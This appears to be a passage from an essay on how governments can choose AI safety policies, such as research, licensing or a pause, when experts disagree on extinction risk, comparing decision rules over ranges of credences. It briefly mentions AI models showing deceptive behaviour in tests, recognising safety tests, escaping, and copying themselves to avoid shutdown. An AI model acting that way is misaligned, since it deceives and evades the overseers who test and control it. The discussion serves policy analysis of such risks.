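Governments have shown that they can act quickly on a small scale. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and limits on customers don't prevent internal use, which is where the Hugging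 Face attack began. Neither these restrictions nor OpenAI's own two-week halt is much evidence of whether a country could sustain a costly pause for a year.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for doubt. It lists commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It says that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and argues that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to in 2020. Someone less worried could reply that these signs were false alarms, because people in 2020 didn't foresee that fairly weak models would show such behaviour in tests. Both readings count against a conditional policy, because either companies ignored good warning signs or informed people would have chosen poor ones.

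Competition makes inaction more likely. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that releases a company from its promise if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy similarly lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Such a clause protects careful companies from falling behind, but it also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest.

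Uncertainty about where the danger begins can have the same effect. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back. AI companies could be in a similar position if none of them knows which sign would make the others stop.

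### When a decision rule makes information unwelcome

For a single expert who maximises expected value, free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. The expert can always ignore the evidence, and it may lead to a better choice.

The value of the evidence still depends on the expert's credence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* recommends reporting the range of values across the whole credal set. In the running example, the value of the sign to an expert is how much the conditional policy improves on the best of the original five packages. It is zero for the sceptic, who would not pause even after the sign, and for the worried expert, who would rather pause at once. It is highest, at 14.75 units, for someone with a credence of 12%, so monitoring for warning signs appeals most to people in the middle of the range.

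The same paper shows that a government using Γ-maximin can value information more than any expert does. Suppose one expert is certain that a pause would work, another is certain that it would backfire, and the wrong decision would cause a loss of 10 units. Neither expert would value a study of the question, because each is sure of the answer. But without a study, the government's worst expected loss is 10 units whether or not it pauses. A perfect study would reduce that loss to zero, so it is worth 10 units to the government.

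Γ-maximin can also make a government refuse free information. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate this with ten black and ten white marbles, divided in unknown proportions between two urns of ten. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the draw, the chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average and a gambler should take it.

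If the gambler learns which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%. With either urn, the bet's worst expected payoff is now −1, so a gambler using Γ-maximin declines it and gets nothing. A gambler who foresees this would pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told.

A safety test could put a regulator in the same position. Suppose the experts agree that there is a 50% chance a model is safe, but disagree completely about what the test results mean. Some find a clean result reassuring, while others take it as a sign that the model recognised the test. Their credences therefore spread out whichever result comes back. A regulator using Γ-maximin might approve the model without the test but reject it after either result, and so would prefer not to run the test.

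In such cases, the plan with the best worst case at the start differs from the choice with the best worst case after the news. Seidenfeld and others call this time inconsistency. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) explains it by imagining the decision-maker playing against an opponent who picks the true distribution from the credal set. The original plan is right if the opponent has to pick before the news arrives, and the later choice is right if the opponent can pick afterwards. The composition of the urns doesn't change when the gambler hears about the coin, which is a reason to stick to the original plan.

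Bradley and Steele reply that the problem is Γ-maximin. They defend a more permissive rule that, like maximality, rules out only dominated options, and they prove that this rule sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

That permissiveness can let a government end up worse off, on every expert's view, than if it had chosen research alone. Suppose it adopts the conditional policy and spends an extra unit preparing for a late pause. When the warning sign appears, the sceptic's credence is 1.8% and the worried expert's is 86%, so the sceptic opposes pausing and the worried expert strongly favours it. Neither option dominates the other, so maximality lets the government choose either. If it then cancels the pause, it has spent one unit more than research alone would have cost and gained nothing.

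A binding commitment would solve both problems. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more evidence is always preferable for someone who is certain to follow the plan that looked best at the start. Evidence gives that person more plans to choose from without removing any. For example, someone who checks the weather forecast can still plan to take an umbrella regardless, but can also plan to take one only if rain is forecast. In the urn example, a gambler who had committed to betting whatever the news would have no reason to avoid hearing it.

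A government can't be certain that its promises will be kept, since a later government may have different advisers. Mengesha proposes making promises expensive to break. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file if-then plans in a public registry. Each plan would state the trigger, the response and the resources set aside for it. Those who failed to act when their trigger occurred could forfeit a bond.

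In the running example, a decision-maker with the sceptic's credence would expect a pause after the sign to cost 50 units and save about 5. The bond would have to be worth about 45 units to make this person pause. A smaller bond would be enough for someone closer to being convinced. A large bond would also cause some pauses after false alarms, so it is worth having only if the sign was well chosen.

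### Planning without agreed probabilities

Mengesha's registry draws on robust decision-making, a method that tests strategies against hundreds of plausible futures to find where each fails. Planners do not need to agree on how likely the futures are. Related methods already guide Dutch flood protection and US defence planning.

Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to government preparations for an AI crisis. They criticise the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for the highest-ranked ones. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

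Their alternative is to collect very different scenarios and ask which government capabilities, such as detecting an escaped model or shutting down its computers, would help in each. The scenarios cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each kind, they look for scenarios that differ in three ways, including whether someone caused the crisis deliberately. They then rank the capabilities under several decision rules. One favours capabilities that help in many futures without backfiring, and another counts only those with no substitute in the worst cases.

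In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. A government could therefore start on these before deciding how cautious to be. The evidence is thin, though, because the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice.

The method also doesn't remove the need to judge what is likely. If a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it helps, every scenario counts equally, and whoever chooses the scenarios influences the result. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American list of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. They try to limit this bias by deciding how scenarios should differ before collecting them. A sceptic could still object that using a library of extreme crises means assuming that such crises deserve a large budget.

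Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but the pilot's raters thought them much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. A government that intends to wait for a warning sign would have to build these capabilities before the sign appears.

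## How do the verdicts change with who counts as an expert?

Whoever chooses the experts for a credal set influences the result. The range used so far, from 0.001 to 0.25, comes from two groups in one study. If the government had asked other people, the ends of the range would have been different, and so would some of the verdicts.

### Moving the ends of the range

The next table keeps the invented packages as they were and changes only the lowest and highest credence on the panel.

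| Credences | Robustly better than nothing | Maximal | E-admissible | Γ-maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.25 | Research | Research, threshold, licensing, pause | Research, threshold, pause | Pause |
| 0.0001 to 0.25 | None | All five | All but licensing | Pause |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | Research | Research, threshold | Research, threshold | Threshold |
| 0.001 to 0.99 | Research | Research, threshold, licensing, pause | Research, threshold, pause | Pause |
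| 0.02 to 0.25 | Research, threshold | Threshold, licensing, pause | Threshold, pause | Pause |

At a credence of 0.0001, doing nothing beats research by 0.04 units. Doing nothing is then admissible again, because no package is preferred to it by every expert. If the highest credence falls to 0.05, the threshold package beats both licensing and a pause across the whole range, so neither is admissible. Raising the highest credence to 0.99 changes no verdict, although it increases the pause's worst expected loss from 150 to 446.

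Admitting one extreme sceptic can therefore matter more than admitting one extreme pessimist, partly because the packages' expected losses cross only at credences between 0.0005 and 0.18. An expert at 0.99 ranks all five packages in the same order as an expert at 0.25, whereas the original sceptic's credence of 0.001 is only twice the lowest crossing point. If research cost a tenth as much, even an expert at 0.0001 would want it.

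The verdicts also depend on the list of policies, which includes nothing more drastic than a pause. Suppose the government could also join a worldwide ban that costs 300 units and removes 95% of the risk. At credence p, the ban's expected loss would be 300 + 50p, which is lower than the pause's only when p is above about 0.71. The pause dominates the ban on the original panel. If the panel includes an expert at 0.99, the ban becomes E-admissible and replaces the pause as the Γ-maximin choice.

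Part of the asymmetry doesn't depend on the numbers. Adding an expert can never add a policy to the list of robustly better ones, because that standard requires everyone's agreement, and can never remove one from the lists of maximal and E-admissible policies. An expert can keep a policy off the first list by thinking that the risk is tiny, as a sceptic does, or that the policy is useless, as a pessimist might.

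### Who could be on the panel?

A panel has to judge the risk, the policies' effects and their costs, and no profession knows about all three. AI researchers know how the systems work, safety specialists have thought most about how they could fail, economists can better estimate the cost of a pause, and forecasters have practice turning mixed evidence into probabilities.

Which policies remain can depend on whether we use the AI experts' estimates or the superforecasters'. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' extinction estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. In the example, that range leaves research, the threshold package and a pause, which ties with the threshold package at exactly 12%. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ran from close to zero to 1%. If we treat the lower figure as zero, only doing nothing and research remain.

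A government might try to settle who counts as an expert by checking whose past forecasts were more accurate. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening that early, and specialists had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists gave 24.6%.

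That result seems to favor the specialists, but they were further off than the superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen and on carbon capture, where both groups expected too much progress. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, so removing the least accurate members would not reliably move either end of the range.

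Different professions also gave similar answers in a newer survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists, 97 think-tank researchers and 58 superforecasters whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. The median expert gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Individuals differed far more than professions. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

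Waiting for more results will help only a little. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points. It is also unclear whether the side that turns out to be right about 2030 deserves more trust about 2100.

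Experts could also be selected by testing what they know, but the choice of test would favour one side. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, so a test on AI safety would remove mostly sceptics. A test on machine learning might remove a few of the worried experts, since safety researchers knew slightly less about some technical topics. The survey can't show whether knowing about safety leads to worry or results from it.

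Some good forecasters also disagree with the superforecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a very strong record, has put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. AI models may soon have a claim to count as experts too. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute found several models whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But these models have learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their estimates may add little independent evidence.

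### Choosing members for their answers

A government could choose its experts to suit the policy it wanted and still truthfully say it had consulted experts. If it wanted a pause, it could invite only experts with credences of at least 9%, all of whom would expect a pause, and every other package, to be better than doing nothing. If it wanted to do nothing, it would need only one member with a credence of 0.01% to be able to say that the experts disagreed about even the cheapest package.

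The 2023 study is a poor source for the ends of a range, because its organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the study's full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that one of the most informative signs for each group was whether its own peers changed their minds. Eleven people from one social network are therefore less informative than eleven who formed their views separately.

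People also select themselves into the groups that count as experts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement. Samotsvety says that recruiting some members through social connections made it "a bit more EA-skewed". Only about a tenth of the people Field invited answered the survey, and the views of the rest are unknown.

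It would be safer to fix the criteria for membership before asking anyone for their credence, and to let people with opposing views nominate some of the members. Even then, the panel might not agree on anything. Yann LeCun would pass any test of scientific standing that Geoffrey Hinton passes, and LeCun's credence is effectively zero. With him on the panel, no package in the example is robustly better than doing nothing. Whoever is on the panel, the government could still truthfully report that research is worth buying for anyone who has a credence above 0.0005 and accepts the package's assumed cost and effects.

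### Can these numbers support a policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is a more basic problem than who counts as an expert. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, which are called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely people would be to lose control of a superintelligent machine.

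Another method is to calculate the probability from a theory. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governments' responses to it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine a forecaster F who always states the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same except that G never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

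The number is so large partly because luck with the questions swamps a tiny difference in skill. If F and G answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events. Let ε be the lowest probability G will state, and suppose, as the essay does, that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F's average advantage per question is then about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is roughly

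$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{\varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2} \approx \frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions, of which only about 1,100 would be about events with a true probability below 1%. G's mistake is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. But the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and good answers to hundreds of questions about other rare events might still be weak evidence of accuracy about AI.

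Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while someone who says 1% instead of one in a million is penalized very little if it doesn't. An unsure forecaster may therefore choose a number from the upper part of their own range. If many do so, the bottom of the published range is too high, and the agreement about research in the example depends on the bottom of the range.

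The way someone asks the question can matter even more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. A follow-up gave examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for odds of "1-in-X", and the median was one in 30 million. Someone with the first credence should choose the threshold package in the example, and someone with the second should do nothing. Experts may be harder to sway than these members of the public, but a government should at least ask its panel both ways.

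Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is political. They object to restricting freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they think people who want restrictions must justify their high estimates of risk, while opponents don't have to justify low ones. This argument counts most against licensing and a pause. It hardly counts against research, which restricts nobody, although taxpayers still pay for it.

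One objection is that leaving AI unrestricted also imposes a risk on people, which many of them reasonably reject. A reader commenting on the essay raises another objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are "likely to increase" it. Their political argument would still hold, because it depends on who bears the burden of justification, but they need separate evidence for their claim that restrictions are harmful.

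Defenders of forecasting reply that governments will act on some view of the risk anyway, and that a number is easier to examine than a word like "negligible". Stating probabilities also commits people in advance to a limit on how much an event should change their minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic could consistently raise the risk estimate at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. A colleague who puts the catastrophe at 10% and the attack at 80% could rise to 12.5% at most. In the example, the sceptic still wouldn't pay for research after the attack.

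They add that forecasts can be useful even when experts disagree about which past cases are relevant. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published confident predictions on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting wars a few weeks ahead, but weak evidence for forecasting human extinction, which has never happened, unlike invasions. Numbers also don't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

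A better reply here is that a range needs less precision than an average. To know that research beats doing nothing in the example, a government only needs to be confident that the risk is above 0.0005. It doesn't have to decide between 0.001 and 0.25. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study similarly said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying call for the same policy response. In the example, both probabilities justify funding research, but they lead to different packages, because an expert at 1% would stop at research and one at 25% would add a pause.

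However, a range depends heavily on its two most extreme members, whose numbers may be the least reliable. The median forecast in the tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual one because individual errors partly cancelled out, which doesn't happen at the ends of a range. And if all the experts share a bias, the true risk could lie outside the range. Keeping the whole range is therefore a good answer to the objection that the numbers are imprecise, but not to the objection that they have no basis.

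### Reporting belief and plausibility instead

Lohn agrees that a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for, but wants experts to give more numbers. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one star is certain, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number doesn't show the ignorance measured by the gap between 1/6 and 4/6.

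For AI, Belief is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. An expert would answer two extra questions, one about each kind of evidence.

Lohn imagines the sceptics and the concerned group sharing a Belief of 0.0005. Plausibility is then about 0.50 for the sceptics and 0.998 for the concerned group. If a government uses Belief as its value of p in the five-package example, research exactly breaks even for both groups and nothing else is worthwhile. If it uses Plausibility, both groups should choose a pause.

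Their disagreement about the probability would then no longer matter. The decision would depend on whether the government requires evidence of danger before it restricts anyone, or evidence of safety before it allows training to continue. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of who has to justify what suggests using Belief. A government that used Plausibility would tend to adopt drastic policies whenever experts admitted that they knew little. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive action.

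Merging several experts' answers requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another 20%. The remaining 85% and 80% could represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, or just ignorance. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' figures together, but Dempster's discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's counts that part as ignorance. Both assume that the experts have independent evidence. A third method, logarithmic pooling, is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

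| How the government reads and merges the answers | Belief | Plausibility | Best package in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is confidence in safety, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% | Threshold |
| Remainder is confidence in safety, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% | Threshold on Belief, pause on Plausibility |
| Remainder is ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% | Pause |
| Remainder is confidence in safety, logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% | Pause |

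The first row is particularly odd because both experts are above 12%, so each would choose a pause, but merging their figures leads to the threshold package. This happens because Dempster's rule treats each expert as separate evidence that AI is safe, so together they make a stronger case for safety than either does alone. That could be right if they had studied different things. But AI experts mostly argue over the same papers and incidents, so pooling is the more natural choice, and it leads back to a pause.

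Lohn accepts that the rules can give strange results and that people have less practice in estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities. The two figures also aren't always bounds on the probability once conflicting experts have been merged, so they can't always be treated as the ends of a credal set. The two extra questions are still worth asking before merging the experts' views. If a sceptic's low credence rests on strong evidence of safety, the government can ask to see that evidence. A sceptic with very little evidence either way may have good reason to support research that would supply some.

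## How should one choose when several policies remain admissible?

Very different policies can remain admissible even when the expert panel is fixed. With credences from 0.001 to 0.25, four of the five invented packages are maximal and three are E-admissible. Under either rule, a government may fund research and do nothing else, or it may pause frontier training. The main objection to these rules is that they permit too much where experts disagree most.

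### A rule that permits almost anything

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, supports this complaint with an example from charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child a wish. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets, and the evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The nets look like the obvious choice if only these direct effects count. But saving children may also raise the population or lower it, since parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. If the distant future matters enough, that slight change outweighs the lives saved. The wish is then better than the nets under some of the distributions that the evidence leaves open, so maximality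 permits either donation.

Mogensen doesn't recommend granting wishes and is inclined to think that the usual ranking is right, but knows of no decision theory that supports this ranking without understating how uncertain we are. Efforts to reduce AI risk face the same problem, because there is little evidence that they achieve their long-run aims. In the AI example, every package except doing nothing includes safety research. If one expert expected that research to backfire badly enough, doing nothing would therefore be maximal, however many others disagreed.

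One reply is to use a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits only options that are best on at least one distribution. If the nets do harm by increasing the population, then family planning should do more good than granting a wish, so the wish may not be best on any distribution and would then be excluded. Mogensen considers this reply but doubts that there is always an alternative with reliable enough effects. In the AI example, switching to E-admissibility rules out only licensing.

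Another reply is that people who still prefer the nets must trust some distributions more than others, and that an unweighted set doesn't represent this difference. That is plausible, but anyone who adds weights has to defend them.

Some defenders accept that several policies can remain admissible. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that we may have to suspend judgement when the evidence gives no reason to prefer one way of weighing conflicting considerations over another. That position is reasonable for a philosopher, but a government that suspends judgement keeps the status quo as its policy.

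The range may also be too wide. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that considering too few possibilities wrongly rules options out, while considering too many wrongly keeps them in. If the government had good reason to consider only credences from 2% to 10%, the threshold package would beat the other four across that whole range. But if it narrowed the range just to get an answer, it would be choosing its experts for their conclusions. Dominitz and Manski also hold that once the dominated options are removed, there are reasonable ways to choose among the rest but no single best way.

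### Levi's second step

Levi applies a worst-case test only to the E-admissible options. In the example, these are research, the threshold package and a pause. The test selects the pause, as does Γ-maximin.

The two rules can differ when the most cautious option isn't the best under any probability in the range. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) discusses a case in which an event has a probability between 30% and 80%. One option pays 1 if the event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The third has the highest worst-case expected payoff, so Γ-maximin chooses it. Levi's rule excludes it, because one of the first two always has an expected payoff of at least 0.5. Levi's rule then chooses the first option, although its expected payoff could be as low as 0.3.

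Γ-maximin and Levi's rule also disagree if the AI panel includes the expert who expects a pause to backfire. Γ-maximin then chooses licensing. Levi's rule excludes licensing because no expert ranks it first, and its second step chooses the threshold package. If the credal set includes mixtures of the experts' credences, as Levi wants, licensing becomes E-admissible and both rules choose it.

The second step therefore does narrow the choice, but it is as pessimistic as Γ-maximin about the options that remain.

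### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy on a given distribution is how much worse it does there than the best available policy. Leonard Savage proposed judging options by their regret in 1951, because he found the worst-case rule too pessimistic. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\text{choose the } a \in A \text{ that minimises } \max_{P \in C}\left[L(a,P) - \min_{b \in A} L(b,P)\right]$$

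In the example, each package's regret is largest at one end of the range, so we only need to check the two ends. The table includes the conditional policy, which funds research now and pauses only if a warning sign appears. Adding it doesn't change the other packages' worst regrets, because it isn't the best option at either end.

| Package | Regret at p = 0.001 | Regret at p = 0.25 | Worst regret |
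|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| Research | 0 | 75.05 | 75.05 |
| Threshold | 1.85 | 52 | 52 |
| Licensing | 19.75 | 45 | 45 |
| Pause | 49.45 | 0 | 49.45 |
| Conditional policy | 2.27 | 20.68 | 20.68 |

Among the original five packages, minimax regret chooses licensing, which isn't the best package for any expert. Licensing is a compromise whose largest shortfall from the best package is smaller than any other package's. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) prove in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* that the option with the smallest worst regret is always maximal, but as licensing shows, it doesn't have to be E-admissible. The lottery with a 75% chance of the threshold package and a 25% chance of a pause has a worst regret of only 39.

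The choice also depends on options that the government doesn't take. If the government removes the pause from the list, the best package at p = 0.25 is licensing, and the threshold package's worst regret falls from 52 to 7. The threshold package is then the minimax regret choice. Someone who wanted licensing could therefore get it by insisting that the pause stay on the list, even if the pause had no chance of being adopted.

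Small changes in the panel can also change which policy is chosen. If the highest credence rose from 25% to 27%, the pause would replace licensing, and if it fell below 18%, the threshold package would. The conditional policy is much less sensitive to such changes. It has the smallest worst regret of the six packages until the highest credence passes about 36%. But this depends on how often the warning sign appears. If it appeared in only 30% of dangerous worlds, the conditional policy's worst regret would be about 58, and licensing would again have the smallest.

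A government may prefer a shortlist to a single answer. Nakharutai and colleagues extend the regret rule so that it returns at most a set number of options, chosen so that the government loses as little as possible by leaving out the others. With a limit of two, the extended rule reduces the original five packages to the threshold package and the pause. The largest possible loss then comes from leaving out licensing, which beats the threshold package by at most 7 units. The best pair excludes licensing even though it is the best single choice by the same standard.

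In climate policy, minimax regret has favoured faster action. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and economy, found the best policy for each, and then tested every policy on all 100. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximises expected welfare, with all models weighted equally, does so nearly thirty years later. Rennels and colleagues say the two differ because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little.

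AI policy may not have the same asymmetry. In the example, the two kinds of mistake are nearly equally bad, so a small change in the highest credence can change the answer. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 2,000 units instead of 1,000, the pause would be the clear choice, with a worst regret of 49 against 120 for licensing. A regret-based case for drastic action therefore depends on good estimates of the losses on each side.

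### How much of the range favours each policy?

Both the worst-case rules and minimax regret depend on the ends of the range. Another approach is to ask how much of the range supports each policy. Jansen and colleagues define an option's "maximal extent" as the greatest distance between two distributions on which it is best, which measures how much experts' credences could differ while they still agree on that option. Since the set of such distributions might be long but thin, they also measure the largest regular shape that fits inside it.

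The experts in the example differ only about p, so both measures rank the packages by the length of the interval of p where each is best. That interval is 0.13 long for the pause, 0.1005 for the threshold package and 0.0185 for research. The next table gives each interval as a percentage of the range, on both a linear scale and a logarithmic one, where going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 1% to 10%.

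| Package | Original five, even scale | Original five, log scale | With conditional policy, even scale | With conditional policy, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 7% | 54% | 4% | 43% |
| Threshold | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional policy | – | – | 66% | 50% |
| Pause | 52% | 13% | 30% | 7% |

Among the original packages, the pause ranks first on one scale and research ranks first on the other. The experts' credences are the same in both cases, so the choice between the most drastic package and the cheapest depends only on the scale.

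Choosing a scale amounts to weighting the experts. The even scale gives more than half of the total weight to credences above 12%, and the log scale gives more than half to credences below 2%. The average credence is about 12.6% on the even scale and 4.5% on the log scale. A government that accepted either set of weights could minimise the expected loss, which would mean choosing a pause with the even weights or the threshold package with the log weights. The share rule instead picks research with the log weights because it counts how often a package is best and ignores by how much.

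*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) discusses this problem for an older rule of the same kind, Martin Starr's 1966 domain criterion, which gives every possible probability distribution equal weight. Precise weights on the distributions imply a single average distribution, which people who use credal sets wanted to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in response that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one distribution in the set were correct. If the evidence supports nothing more precise than the whole set, no member is correct, and the weights only measure the size of the set's parts. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this answer is. It is less persuasive for a government that built its credal set from experts because one of them might be right.

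Counting first choices can also split the vote, as happens in elections. Suppose the government adds to the options a stricter pause that costs 68 units and removes 70% of the risk. Every expert above 18% prefers the stricter version. On the even scale, the original pause's share falls to 24% and the stricter one gets 28%, so the threshold package wins with 40%. Yet some kind of pause is still the first choice across more than half of the range.

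One could use the distance between experts more modestly, to grade maximal policies that are no expert's favourite. Jansen and colleagues propose accepting such a policy only if the distributions under which it does at least as well as each of its rivals are close together. Licensing does at least as well as the threshold package only at credences of 18% or above, and at least as well as the pause only at 10% or below, so the experts who defend it against each must be at least eight percentage points apart. Once the conditional policy is on the list, the threshold package is also no expert's favourite, but its defenders need to be only 1.5 points apart, so it is the better compromise by this test.

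### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Robust decision-making, the planning method behind Mengesha's proposed registry, combines this with a search for options that do well across many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the result to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Probability distributions take the place of voters. A policy gets a vote from each distribution under which its expected loss is below some limit, and the policy with the most votes is chosen.

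This avoids the vote-splitting problem, because an expert who approves of one pause can approve of both. It works only if the limit is fixed in advance. Planners usually define "good enough" by regret, so adding an option can make an acceptable policy unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute limit for catastrophic risks. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be no less catastrophic if we learned that nothing could have stopped it.

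Suppose the government sets the limit at 60 units, the expected loss from a 6% chance of catastrophe. The threshold package is then acceptable at every credence up to 7.25%, research up to 6.7%, doing nothing up to 6%, licensing up to 5.7% and a pause up to 2.5%. Every package is acceptable from the bottom of the range up to its cut-off, so the threshold package, which has the highest cut-off, has the widest approval whatever the scale and however one weights the credences.

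The choice now depends on the limit, as it depended on the weights before. Research wins if the limit is below about 18 units, the threshold package wins between 18 and 98, and a pause wins between 98 and about 200. At 250 units every package, including doing nothing, is acceptable to every expert, so the rule no longer helps. If the conditional policy is on the list, it wins at any limit from about 10 to 120 units. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that being good enough could be a requirement for any policy, with other considerations deciding between those that meet it.

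A limit is easier to debate in public than a scale for probabilities, because it is the most expected loss a society is prepared to accept. But experts can't discover the right limit by studying AI.

### More confidence when more is at stake

All these methods use the same range of credences whether the decision is about a small grant or a worldwide ban. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that they shouldn't. Hill imagines a doctor who puts the chance of a disease at two thirds for each of two patients. The tests all agree for one patient but conflict for the other. It seems reasonable to be more cautious about invasive treatment for the second patient, even though the probabilities are the same.

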